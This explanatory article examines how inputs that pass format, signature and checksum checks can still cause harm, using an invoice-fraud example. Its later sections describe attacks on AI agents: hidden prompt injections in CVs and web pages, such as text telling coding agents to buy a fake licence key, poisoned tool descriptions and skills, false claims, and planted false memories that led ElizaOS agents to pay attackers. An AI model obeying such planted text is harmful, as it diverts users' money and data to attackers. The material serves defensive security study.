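# Detecting harmful inputs that pass format and computation checks in AI systems

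## What a check can establish about an input

Input validation means examining data before a program acts on it. For example, a web form might reject a date in the thirteenth month, and a phone might block an update that lacks the maker's digital signature. AI systems need validation for the same reasons as other software, but they take in a wider range of material. A language model, which is a program trained to continue text, may read emails, web pages, contracts and the output of other programs. An assistant that runs on such a model can then act on what it has read by sending messages, changing records or paying bills.

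The usual checks on format, signature and computation work well, but an input can pass all of them and still lead to an action that the system's owner would never have allowed. The problem then is what the input means to the system. An attack that works through the meaning of a validly formed input is called a semantic attack.

### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The assistant reads the accounts mailbox, matches invoices to orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. An email arrives from the account of a long-standing supplier. It refers to a real invoice for goods the company received and gives new bank details for the payment. A thief wrote the email after taking over the supplier's account some weeks earlier and reading the correspondence.

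The assistant updates the supplier's record and prepares the payment. Every required field is present and has the right type. The account number passes its checksum, a calculation on the digits that catches typing mistakes, because the thief's account is real. The amount is too small to require a person's approval. The email passes a test of origin because it came from the supplier's mailbox. But the supplier never asked for the change, and the money goes to the thief.

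Every check in this story worked as its designers intended.

### Five questions about one input

People who say that a system has "validated" an input may mean any of five things.

- Is the input well formed? A program compares the data with a description of the required structure, often a schema. A pass establishes that the fields, types and ranges are right.
- Does it come from the claimed source? A password, key or signature ties the input to an account or to whoever holds the key. The person at the keyboard may have stolen either.
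- Does it obey a stated rule? "The amount is below 10,000 euros" is a rule that a program can evaluate, and so is "the account is on the approved list".
- Did the system process it correctly? Cryptographic proofs and special hardware can establish that a stated program ran on this input and produced that output.
- Is it benign? In other words, can the system act on the input without doing anything that its policy or its user forbids?

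A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. If an honest supplier forgets the invoice number, the input is malformed but harmless. The thief's input has the right form, the mailbox is real and the amount is within the limit. If the assistant also processed it correctly, a proof of correct processing would only confirm that the assistant did what the thief asked.

Following the company's rules is the property closest to being benign. If the company could express everything it wants as rules that a program could evaluate with the data it has, checking those rules would settle whether an input is benign. Some of what it wants can be expressed this way. The rule "Pay only to accounts that the supplier has confirmed by telephone" would have stopped this payment, but it would also delay payment to an honest supplier who had changed banks, until somebody called. The company mainly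 wants to know whether the supplier asked for the change, and the email does not contain that information.

### How security guidance words the distinction

Syntactic validation checks that an input has the required structure, such as its grammar, schema, types and ranges. Semantic validation checks that its content is correct and acceptable in the context where the system will use it. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance for software developers, makes much the same distinction. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) summarises OWASP's version as checking the syntax of structured fields and checking that their values are correct in a specific business context. According to *C5* (2018), OWASP's entry on validating inputs, neither validation nor escaping (rewriting special characters so that they lose their special effect) helps when an application has to accept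 HTML, the markup language of web pages, from its users.

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out two levels of verification for requests to an application programming interface (API). An API is the set of commands through which one program calls another. A service must first confirm that each request matches the API's definition, with every expected field present and of the correct type, and no unexpected fields. It must then check that the valid input is not malicious, which Chandramouli and Butcher define as "any input that is syntactically valid but attempts to get the system to misbehave". Their example is a name field that accepts any non-empty string shorter than 100 characters, even though such a string can be an attack on the database behind the form.

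The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, defines input validation broadly. Its entry on the subject, CWE-20, covers any product that fails to check, or checks incorrectly, that input has the properties "required to process the data safely and correctly". These properties include correct syntax, consistency between data elements, conformance to business rules, and authenticity, for instance through a cryptographic signature. MITRE warns that "input validation" has very different meanings to different people.

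In one example from MITRE's catalogue, a shop's program multiplies a fixed price of 20.00 by whatever quantity the customer enters, so a customer who enters a negative number receives a credit instead of a bill. The number is a valid integer, but the program has no rule against negative quantities. In another, a field that expects colours receives the word "boat", which is syntactically valid if the check only looks for letters and digits. A programmer can fix each problem with one more line of code.

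The surname O'Reilly is common and should pass any sensible check on names, but a program cannot safely paste it unchanged into a database command, because the apostrophe has a special function there. Deleting the apostrophe would reduce the danger but record the wrong name. Whether the string is safe depends on where the program will put it, so a check on the name alone cannot establish that.

### What "benign" means

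NIST's wording makes malice depend on an attempt, and so on someone's intention. For a system that acts on what it reads, harm is better defined by the result. If an honest supplier mistypes its new account number and enters a stranger's, the payment goes to the wrong account even though nobody intended it. So an input is harmful if processing it leads to something that the system's stated policy or the user's authorisation forbids, and benign otherwise.

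Under this definition, the same sentence can be benign for one user and harmful for another. Suppose an honest supplier writes, "From this month, please pay us at the account below". At one company, the finance director has already spoken to the supplier about its new bank and has told the assistant to adopt the details when they arrive. At another, a clerk has told the assistant to pay approved invoices to the accounts on file. If the assistant changes the account and pays, it follows the director's instructions but goes beyond the clerk's. An auditor who only asks for a summary of the mailbox faces no such risk, even if a thief wrote the sentence, as long as the assistant only summarises.

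A program that checks only the text must give the director's email and the clerk's email the same label, because their text is identical, so it must mislabel at least one of them. A better program would also have to check at least the policy, what this user has authorised, and what the system is about to do.

Conventional software already supplies part of this. Chandramouli and Butcher want every request to face checks on two identities, the program making the call and the person on whose behalf it calls. The receiving service should authenticate both (establish who they are) and authorise both (establish that they may do this). They also observe that permission to see a record does not always extend to every field in it, since a record may hold internal debugging information that an outside caller should never receive. These checks are worth having, but they would not have stopped the thief,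 because the assistant is allowed to send payments and the clerk is allowed to have invoices paid, even though nobody authorised this payee.

Under this definition, an input that the stated policy doesn't cover counts as benign however bad its effects, so a careless policy makes a system look safer than it is. Every measurement of a detector (a program, often itself a model, that labels inputs as harmful or benign) also depends on who decided which inputs were harmful. This applies to both recall, the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that it flags. Test data that records only the text of each input, and not who was asking for what, can't be used to distinguish the director from the clerk.

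### A notation for the gap

Kim and colleagues, who work at Korea University, offer a compact way to write down what a passed check leaves open. They consider an artifact A, which may be a message, a login token, a software package or a request, on its way from one domain to another. A domain here is a set of components that share a security policy, and the place where A passes between two of them is a trust boundary. The receiving domain validates A. If A passes, the pass establishes a set of assertions about it, Φ(A). The receiving domain also has requirements, R(A), which must hold if it is to process A safely. A "trust boundary semantic gap" exists when

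Φ(A) ⊭ R(A)

that is, when the assertions do not entail the requirements.

Φ(A) entails R(A) only if every requirement in R(A) is true in every possible situation where all the assertions in Φ(A) are true, so one counterexample is enough to prove a gap. For the payment, Φ(A) contains roughly the assertions that the fields are complete, the checksum is right, the amount is under the limit, and the request is based on an email from the supplier's mailbox. R(A) also requires that the supplier asked for the change. If an attacker sent the email from a hijacked mailbox, everything in Φ(A) is true but that requirement is not met.

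This notation makes it easy to see which extra checks would help. A second checksum or a currency check would add assertions to Φ(A) but leave a hijacked mailbox just as possible. Calling the telephone number that the company has had on file for years would almost rule it out, because the thief doesn't control that telephone.

Kim and colleagues use "syntactic validation" more broadly than most. They include signatures, certificates and login tokens because these also establish something about an artifact's representation or integrity but leave open whether the receiver should act on it. They restrict the term "gap" to cases where validation exists, its rules match the designers' intent, and the code applies them correctly, so a broken signature check is an ordinary bug and not a gap. They state that their notation defines no automated decision procedure, and a person still has to work out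 what R(A) contains. That is usually the hard part, since design documents often do not state it.

An assertion that goes unverified at one boundary can also pass through the next. Once the receiving domain has accepted A, whatever it sends on carries the unverified assertion, and the next receiver accepts it because it comes from a trusted sender. In the invoice case, for example, the bank receives a well-formed instruction from a genuine customer.

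Kim and colleagues illustrate this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component. An attacker sent a string that the component accepted as a valid log message. The receiving system relied on logged text remaining inert, but the check did not establish that it would. The component treated part of the string as a lookup request and sent a well-formed query to a machine the attacker controlled.

### The 75 incidents

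To show that the pattern recurs, Kim and colleagues examined security incidents from 2014 to 2025. They started with 81 candidates with public evidence of real exploitation, such as advisories from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and technical reports from security firms. They excluded six because the exploited boundary was not designed to validate syntax, so the attack had no check to pass. For each of the remaining 75, they traced the attack across each boundary and recorded what crossed it, what the receiver checked, and what the check did not establish.

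They then labelled each incident along four dimensions. An incident received a label only if the public record indicated that an artifact crossed the relevant boundary, that the receiver accepted it after validation succeeded, and that the attack depended on a property the validation had not established.

| Dimension | What the receiver still lacks after the check | Incidents (of 75) | In the invoice case |
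|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Assurance of who is behind the artifact | 64 (85.3%) | A thief writes from the supplier's real mailbox |
| Spatial (reach) | Assurance of where it leads and how far its effects go | 62 (82.7%) | A valid account number leads to the thief's account |
| Temporal (timing) | Assurance that what was true at the check is still true at use | 40 (53.3%) | The supplier lost control of its mailbox after the company had come to trust it |
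| Interpretation | Assurance of what behaviour it will cause | 59 (78.7%) | The assistant treats a claim in an email as grounds to change a record |

Most incidents carry several labels, three on average, and only five carry a single one. The paper's main case, the compromise of the network-monitoring firm SolarWinds, shows why. The attackers entered the firm's build environment with valid credentials and replaced source files with altered ones just before compilation. The altered code compiled without error, and SolarWinds signed the result. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, which the firm distributed between March and June 2020. Customers who checked the signature and the hash (a short fingerprint of the file) found both correct. According to Kim and colleagues, stronger signature verification could not have detected the change, because SolarWinds signed the file within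 the process the attackers had compromised. An independent rebuild from the original source could have detected it, since it would have produced a different file.

The study includes only incidents in which an attack got past a working check, so its percentages show what was missing in those cases, not what share of all attacks get past such checks. The authors also assigned the labels themselves, using public reports that may make some gaps easier to see than others. They acknowledge that different security architects may identify different gaps at the same boundary.

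The line between included and excluded incidents is also unclear. The six exclusions involved memory-safety violations, injection through missing sanitisation, and flaws in cryptographic code. Yet the incidents kept in the sample include memory corruption and an SQL injection attack on the file-transfer product MOVEit. Another team applying the same rule might well have chosen a somewhat different set of 75.

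The incidents come from operating systems, cloud services, business software, network equipment and software supply chains. They support the claim that a correct check can leave a dangerous gap in many kinds of system, but these counts are not evidence of how often this happens to language models.

### Why a language model has no parameterised query

Conventional software has a complete remedy for one kind of gap in the Interpretation row. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its command by pasting the user's text between quotation marks. The database engine then receives a single string, with nothing to mark which characters came from the programmer and which from the user. If the user enters O'Reilly, the apostrophe ends the quotation early, and the engine treats the rest of the name as part of the command. In an SQL injection attack, the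 attacker enters text that makes the engine run a command of the attacker's choosing.

A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command separate from the data. The programmer writes the command as a template with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name separately. The engine works out the command's structure from the template alone. The name can only fill the place reserved for a value, whatever characters it contains, so the database stores O'Reilly with its apostrophe intact.

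In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. Prompt injection, which resembles SQL injection on the surface, is text in material a model reads that makes the model act for the text's author instead of the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview.

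An application joins the developer's instructions and the CV into a single prompt. The model treats the prompt as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, and predicts each new token from all those before it. It never fixes the structure of the instructions first and then takes in the CV only as a value. Developers can mark off the CV with tags, or train the model to prioritize the instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and David C grants that some of these techniques make an attack harder. But the tags are more tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model likely, not certain, to follow them.

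David C thinks it is "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a measurement, but the reasoning is hard to fault. SQL injection has existed for nearly thirty years. Attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare on websites. Developers are now building generative AI into most kinds of application, and David C thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow if they design without prompt injection in mind.

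The thief's email need not contain any instruction to the assistant, a point that the comparison with SQL tends to obscure. It can simply make the false statement "Our bank details have changed." A parameterised query would have stored the thief's account number correctly, as data, in the right field. Even a language model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have had to accept or reject the claim.

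David C's advice from the analysis therefore applies to more than prompt injection. In security, a confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend splitting such a component up, so that each part holds a single credential and cannot mix up two callers. David C regards a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" that no such redesign will fix, so he focuses on limiting what it can do. A simple version of this, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An outsider may not change the company's payment records, so an assistant reading an outsider's email may not change them either. This rule would have stopped the thief whether the email contained a hidden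 command or just a lie, but it would also have sent every honest change of bank details to a member of staff.

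## Format and schema checks

Before an assistant can use a supplier's message, honest or not, other software has to convert it into data. Format checks take place at this stage.

### From bytes to a record

Suppose that in the invoice case a mail program extracts the details of each request and passes them to the assistant in JSON, a common text format that writes data as named fields. After the thief's email, the message might look like this:

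```json
{
  "request": "change_account",
  "supplier": "S-2041",
  "invoice": "7731",
  "amount": 4860.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "note": "Our bank details have changed. Please use the new account."
}
```

The message arrives as bytes, which are decoded into characters, and a decoding mistake can undermine every later check. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes such a flaw in the database PostgreSQL. If a checking program assumed one byte per character but the database used several bytes for some characters, the program could accept a string that the database read as ending early. Text that the program had treated as data then fell outside the quotation marks.

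A parser next checks the characters against the format's grammar, the set of rules that defines which strings belong to the format. JSON's grammar, for instance, requires a closing brace for every opening one. The parser either builds a tree of fields and values or reports an error.

The schema check works on that tree. The company's schema might require these seven fields and forbid any others. It might also require the request to be one of eight listed words, the amount to be above 0 and below 10,000 with two decimals, the currency to be EUR, the account to be "DE" followed by 20 digits, and the note to have at most 500 printable characters. The thief's message meets all these rules.

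The account number also has to pass its checksum. The number above is a specimen standing in for the thief's. For this type of account number, the program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces D with 13 and E with 14, and divides the result, 370400440532013000131489, by 97. The remainder must be 1, and it is. Any single mistyped digit would have changed the remainder. But the thief's bank calculated the check digits the same way every other bank does, so the thief's real account number passes too.

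The software then accepts the message and passes it to the assistant. If any check had failed, it should have rejected the whole message. Programmers often try to repair bad input by deleting or replacing the suspicious parts. Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017) consider this approach mistaken in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*, because validity is a property of the entire input. They cite a filter in Internet Explorer 8 that rewrote web pages to remove attacks and in doing so made some harmless pages vulnerable.

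### Language-theoretic security

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed these habits into a research programme called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. They treat the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings. The checking code should be a recogniser for that language, which accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. They advise developers to recognise the whole input before acting on any of it, and to keep the input language simple enough that a program can always decide whether a string belongs to it.

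Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows what can happen when a program acts on input before it has finished checking it. The library accepted a short message that stated its own length, and used that length to copy the message into its reply without comparing it with the actual length. According to Bratus and colleagues, a four-byte message could give its length as 65,535 bytes, and the reply would then include that many bytes from the server's memory. A recogniser that had to finish before any other code ran would have found the mismatch.

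XML by design lets a document refer to outside documents, which the parser fetches and inserts before it has finished checking. Bratus and colleagues counted 850 published vulnerabilities related to XML, 216 of them involving such outside references, and 96 related to JSON. These counts are not adjusted for how much software uses each format, but JSON has no feature that makes a parser fetch anything.

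The demand for simplicity comes from the theory of computation, which sorts languages by the machine needed to recognise them. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise regular languages, such as "DE followed by 20 digits". Checking brackets nested to any depth requires a stack, a memory that grows with the depth, and a machine with a stack can recognise the context-free languages. For some richer languages, recognition is undecidable, meaning that no program can give a correct answer on every input.

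A limit on size can make a format much easier to check. *Ultrametric Convergence of Guarded Automata and Applications to Structural Input Validation* (Ilchev, Kiskinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that brackets nested to a fixed maximum depth form a regular language. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (Ganty, Köpf and Valero, 2016) studies messages that state their own length, as in Heartbleed. It proves that no finite set of context-free grammars, applied together, can express the length rule if the length field can be arbitrarily long. If the field has at most *n* digits, the rule can be expressed by one context-free grammar whose size grows only in proportion to *n*.

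A simple input format also helps ensure that two programs read a message the same way. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars define the same language if both are deterministic, which roughly means that a parser never has more than one possible next step. No such algorithm exists for context-free grammars in general.

Sassaman and colleagues illustrate the danger with the certificates that tell a browser which website it has reached. An attacker could request a certificate for a name that began with "www.paypal.com", continued with a null character, and ended in a domain the attacker owned. The issuing authority read the whole name, but some browsers stopped at the null character and accepted the genuinely signed certificate as PayPal's. The attack would have failed if the authority and the browser had both used the same strict grammar.

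A good recogniser prevents attacks that depend on malformed input, on a program acting before checking is complete, or on two parsers reading the same message differently. But a strict recogniser also rejects slightly irregular messages from honest senders. To avoid this, programmers who follow Postel's law, an old rule of internet engineering, are liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues object that this makes parsers behave inconsistently and weakens security.

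LangSec offers little help once a system accepts a very expressive language. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network and accepted other programs as input. Bratus and colleagues note that the program that emptied it "passed input validation", and they argue that no general algorithm could have determined its effects beforehand. The handout *LangSec* similarly calls checking the "benignness" of arbitrary JavaScript "a losing proposition". It advises against accepting such languages, but an assistant that reads email has to accept ordinary English.

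### Constrained decoding

Developers have more control over what a language model writes than over what it reads. For each new token, a model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software also tracks where the output stands in a grammar or schema, and gives zero probability to every token that could not continue a valid output. If the schema requires the field "currency" to have the value "EUR", for example, the software allows only tokens that begin or continue that value after the field name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common way to make this fast, in which a program converts the schema into a state machine once and stores the permitted tokens for each state.

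The method is useful for tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to another program, for example to make a payment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *Decode-Time Grammars* that if the software applies the grammar exactly, every completed output conforms to the grammar, but there is no guarantee that the output will be complete or its meaning correct. The assistant's completed payment call will therefore contain an account number in the right format, but the model still chooses the digits and may take them from the thief's email.

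In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured form and content separately. Five small models did 14 tasks, such as extracting the prices from a receipt, first without constraints and then with each of two constrained-decoding tools. Between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs matched the schema without constraints, and all of them did with either tool. The average content score also rose, to between 0.93 and 1.00 depending on the model and tool. For instance, some models had written prices as text, and the constraint made them write numbers, which were correct.

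The remaining errors were ones the schema allowed. One task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, and the constraint did not prevent this because the schema accepted a list with a single call. Another model made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.". With 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's validity rate by seven percentage points, so the exact percentages mean little. Chavan tested honest mistakes by small models, without an attacker. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes, but a schema that accepts a wrong value from a small model will also accept it from a large one.

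Constrained decoding can change which valid value the model picks. Suppose a grammar allows 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings of zeros and ones that begin with 1, and the model considers every five-digit string equally likely. Each of the 17 valid strings should then have a probability of 1/17. But the decoder checks only which digits can come next. Both 0 and 1 are possible first digits, so it begins with 0 half the time, and after that only 00000 remains. That string therefore has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives these figures to explain how ruling out tokens one at a time distorts a model's output.

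### How much a field can carry

A format check reduces the risk from an input's meaning when it narrows what the sender can say. A sender choosing among *N* valid values for a field can convey at most log₂ *N* bits of information, because each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Eight values give at most 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Printable ASCII, the basic English character set, has 95 characters including the space, so each character carries up to log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits, and 500 characters carry up to about 3,285 bits.

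| Field in the payment message | Valid values | Most bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | 1 | 0 |
| Request | 8 | 3 |
| Amount, from 0.01 to 9,999.99 | 999,999 | about 20 |
| Account, with correct check digits | 10¹⁸ | about 60 |
| Note of 500 characters | 95⁵⁰⁰ | about 3,285 |

A developer can decide what the assistant should do for each of eight possible requests, but not for each of 95⁵⁰⁰ possible notes. An attacker also can't fit a prompt injection into a field that accepts only eight listed words.

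The same idea works for database commands. Patterson's tool Dejector, which Sassaman and colleagues describe, starts with a set of queries an application is known to need. It removes every grammar rule those queries don't use from the database's grammar, then rejects any query that doesn't fit the reduced grammar. It can therefore reject an injected command that is valid SQL, because the command has a structure the application never needs.

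Zhang and colleagues also restrict a model's output, using facts available at the time. When the model has to name a database column, the software permits only columns that exist. In one of their tests, all 90 queries named a nonexistent column when the model could write any name, an error the restriction makes impossible. They also measure how much freedom a constraint leaves by summing log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step. In an example from another programming language, a rule that accepted any name permitted 32,451 tokens at the first step, or about 15 bits, while a stricter rule permitted only names the program had already declared.

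A company could likewise restrict its payment tool to accounts already on file. The thief's new account could then not be entered in a payment call until a person or another tool added it to the file.

The number of bits in a field limits the sender's choice, but the harm may be large even when the choice is small. A field that can only hold "approve" or "reject" carries one bit, which is enough to approve a fraudulent payment. Small choices also add up: 1,095 messages with a 3-bit field carry as many bits as one 500-character note. And if a field holds a web address that the assistant will open, its bit count is a poor guide to what the assistant will read, because the sender can put any amount of text on that page.

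### A restricted language for agents

*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) argues that the security of systems built on language models is inherently a problem of formal languages. It mainly concerns what models write. Programs parse a model's structured output, often with hastily written code, and tools carry out the model's calls. An attacker who can influence the model can use it to exploit flaws in the parsing code or the tools. At one company that routes requests to models, about 21% of requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls. Von Hippel and Miyazono want developers to state the properties a safe output must have, such as "the database tool never deletes data", and check the generated text against them.

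O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, applies LangSec to the messages that AI agents send each other. CBCL, the Common Business Communication Language, has eight basic message types, among them "tell", "ask" and "reply". Agents can define further types in sets called dialects and send the definitions to one another as ordinary messages. A receiving agent installs a dialect only if it passes three checks:

- No definition may refer to itself, directly or through others, so expanding a message always comes to an end.
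- The dialect must declare limits on nesting, size and checking time, with maxima of 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second.
- It may not redefine any of the eight basic types.

O'Connor used a program that checks mathematical proofs to prove that the language remains deterministic context-free however many such dialects an agent installs. A malicious definition that expands into itself, for example, fails the first check before installation. On an Apple M4 processor, the software parses a definition and runs all three checks in about a millionth of a second.

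CBCL cannot express some useful rules. O'Connor lists a checksum over other fields and the sum of the lines on an invoice, both of which the application has to check itself. More importantly for the invoice case, a "tell" message can contain a string of ordinary text, which could be "Our bank details have changed" as easily as "The meeting is at 3pm". O'Connor claims that an agent's parser never confuses instructions with data. That is true of the parser, but a language model that then reads the string receives the words as tokens like any others. O'Connor reports no test with a language model and says that CBCL guarantees "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement".

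One could remove the free text, but many useful tasks depend on it. People use free-text fields for whatever the form's designer did not foresee. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, mentions customers who wrote instructions to the shop in a field meant for content. A person would have understood them, but a machine printed them on a T-shirt. Companies use language models partly because the models can understand such notes too, and a supplier may have good reason to explain that one invoice replaces another or that a delivery was incomplete.

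Von Hippel and Miyazono's approach works well when someone can define the safe outputs by a property of the text, such as "never deletes data", at least for a simple query language. Whether the supplier asked for a new account is not a property of the payment message's text. Deleting the note from the message would remove about 3,285 bits of the thief's choice, but the thief could still redirect the money with the 60 bits in the account field.

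## Kinds of harmful input that pass format checks

A format check lets the sender choose some of the content, such as the wording of a note or the digits of an account number, and an attacker is limited to those choices. The attacks differ in what they make the system treat as true or do. Six kinds act on a running model, while data poisoning acts earlier, on its training examples.

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The invoice assistant is one. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe what the model has in front of it at time *t* as a context with four parts:

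cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

pₜ is the user's request, dₜ is outside material such as emails and web pages, k is fixed knowledge, and hₜ is the stored history of earlier interactions. The model gives each possible sequence of actions a probability that depends on the context, and the agent takes the most probable one. Anyone who can add text to one of these four parts of the context may change what the agent does without modifying the model or the code around it. In the invoice case, the thief added an email to dₜ.

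### Harmful requests in innocent words

Sometimes the user is the attacker. Suppose a clerk wants to pay a friend's firm 18,000 euros, and the company requires a director's approval for any purchase of 10,000 euros or more. The clerk asks the assistant to pay two invoices of 9,000 euros each, with different descriptions. Both requests are well formed and come from an authenticated clerk, each amount is below the limit, and the assistant processes both correctly. But the full purchase requires approval, and neither request shows that it is part of a larger purchase.

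*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, lists as one difference between agents and simple chatbots that harm can come from a combination of individually authorised actions. A check that looks at one request at a time would miss this harm. A monthly limit on the total paid to one firm would stop a dishonest clerk who spreads a harmful payment across several authorised ones, but it would also delay an honest clerk who had two real jobs to pay for.

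The same problem arises when someone asks a chatbot for information it should refuse to give and presents the request as research or fiction. A novelist and a criminal can send the same words, but the criminal's request violates a requirement about its purpose, which the words may not reveal.

### Instructions in material the model reads

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described how an attacker could take control of an application by placing instructions in material that its model would later retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the model directly. The material can be a valid web page from the address the agent meant to visit, but it still violates the requirement that the agent take instructions only from its user and developer.

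Patlan and colleagues tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They gave an agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet. The agent transferred 0.001 ether, Ethereum's currency, to the account of someone who requested it in a reply to the agent's posts. The attack worked first on a test network, where the coins have no value, and then on the main network with real money.

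The reply was an ordinary request that would have been legitimate from the wallet's owner. ElizaOS kept the wallet's secret key away from the model, and the key stayed secret, but this didn't prevent the attack because the model could still call the payment tool. Patlan and colleagues then marked outside text with tags and told the model to treat it as untrusted data, which stopped this particular attack.

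By the summer of 2026 attackers were trying the technique on live websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a site posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. Text hidden from human visitors told coding agents that they had to buy a three-dollar licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 models, and the agent paid when running on four of them.

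The same page was therefore harmful for four of the 26 agents and benign for the other 22. The two campaigns show that attackers are trying this, but not how many agents visited the sites or how much money the attackers made. Zscaler sells security products and ran the tests itself, in an isolated environment.

### False claims

Context manipulation is the use of a false claim that would make the requested action appropriate if it were true. (Patlan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything an attacker adds to the context.) The claim may concern a fact, such as a supplier's bank account, or authority, such as a director's approval. The thief's email about new bank details relied only on a false claim, while the hidden text about the licence key combined an instruction with the false claim that a key was needed. Context manipulation violates the requirement that the claim be true.

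Zscaler's second campaign depended on a false belief of this kind. It used a fake site whose address closely resembled that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site instructed agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank. According to Mascellino, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the models were fooled.

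The comparison worked because it used a fact from outside the input, as a call to the supplier's old telephone number would have done. Separating instructions from data would not have been enough, either here or with the thief's email.

### Tool descriptions and skill files

Agents learn from text which tools they have and how to use them. A tool server gives the agent each tool's name, a schema for its inputs, and a description in ordinary language. Many servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task.

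Telling a model to treat outside text as data does not work well for skills, since a skill is supposed to instruct the agent. Suppose the invoice assistant uses a currency converter whose description also tells the assistant to include the company's supplier list in every call. The description is a valid string in the right field, the converter's publisher wrote it, and the conversions are correct. A scan for malicious code may find nothing, because the harmful part is a sentence in English. The description violates the requirement that it direct the agent only in what the user wants done. Chu notes that an agent cannot tell a malicious server of this kind from a legitimate one.

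The company Ox Security searched 542,207 open-source components for such attacks between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports Ox's findings for two public collections of software packages, npm and PyPI, and for MCP servers and agent skills. The shares below cover only the servers and skills that Ox flagged as suspicious.

| What Ox found | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
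|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful text in a tool's description) | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Ox also found that 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions to send data out. A scanner that looked only for code that runs on installation would have missed every flagged skill.

These figures don't measure how common malicious skills are, because the 26% is a share of only the skills Ox flagged. Ox also decided what counted as suspicious, and it sells products that address the problem. The survey is still useful evidence that plain-language attacks exist in real distribution channels, alongside malicious code.

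Some of Ox's other findings are relevant to the usual ways of deciding whether to trust software. Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer cannot check which code is running. Ox found that 82%, presumably of the flagged servers, were malicious in the first version it saw, so a customer who compared each new version of these servers with the last would have had no clean version to start from.

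According to *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026), tool servers and skills often come from the same registries as ordinary software packages and have the same problems, including hijacked maintainer accounts. An attacker can use such an account to publish a harmful description under the real publisher's name. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* points out that npm took 15 years to acquire controls such as signatures and records of where a package was built, and claims that the agent ecosystem has none of them. The second claim is probably too strong, since a tool server distributed through npm can use npm's controls, but a signature would only establish who published the description. SecureWorld's stronger point is that agents load skills while running, so most of the tools companies use to check software never check the skills.

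### False memories

Many agents store their conversations and retrieve parts of them later. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and connected services. Patlan and colleagues used this shared history to attack one user through the agent's conversation with another.

An attacker sent the agent a message on Discord. The agent answered the harmless question at the end of the message but stored the whole text, including a false record of earlier exchanges. Later, a different user asked the agent on X to make a transfer. The agent retrieved the false record and sent the money to the attacker's account. This took place on a test network, so nobody lost anything.

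The second user's request was genuine and authorized. The stored record had the right format and came from the agent's own database. The agent signed the transaction with the right key, and the blockchain executed it correctly. No check on the transaction could reveal the problem, because the recipient's address was valid and the blockchain contained no information about whom the user wanted to pay. The attack violated the requirement that events recorded in the agent's memory actually happened. Blockchain transactions are irreversible, so the user could not undo the payment.

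In another experiment, again with test money, Patlan and colleagues wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database. The agent then sent a payment to the attacker although the user had named a different recipient. This attack would require access to the database, which is harder to get than a conversation on Discord.

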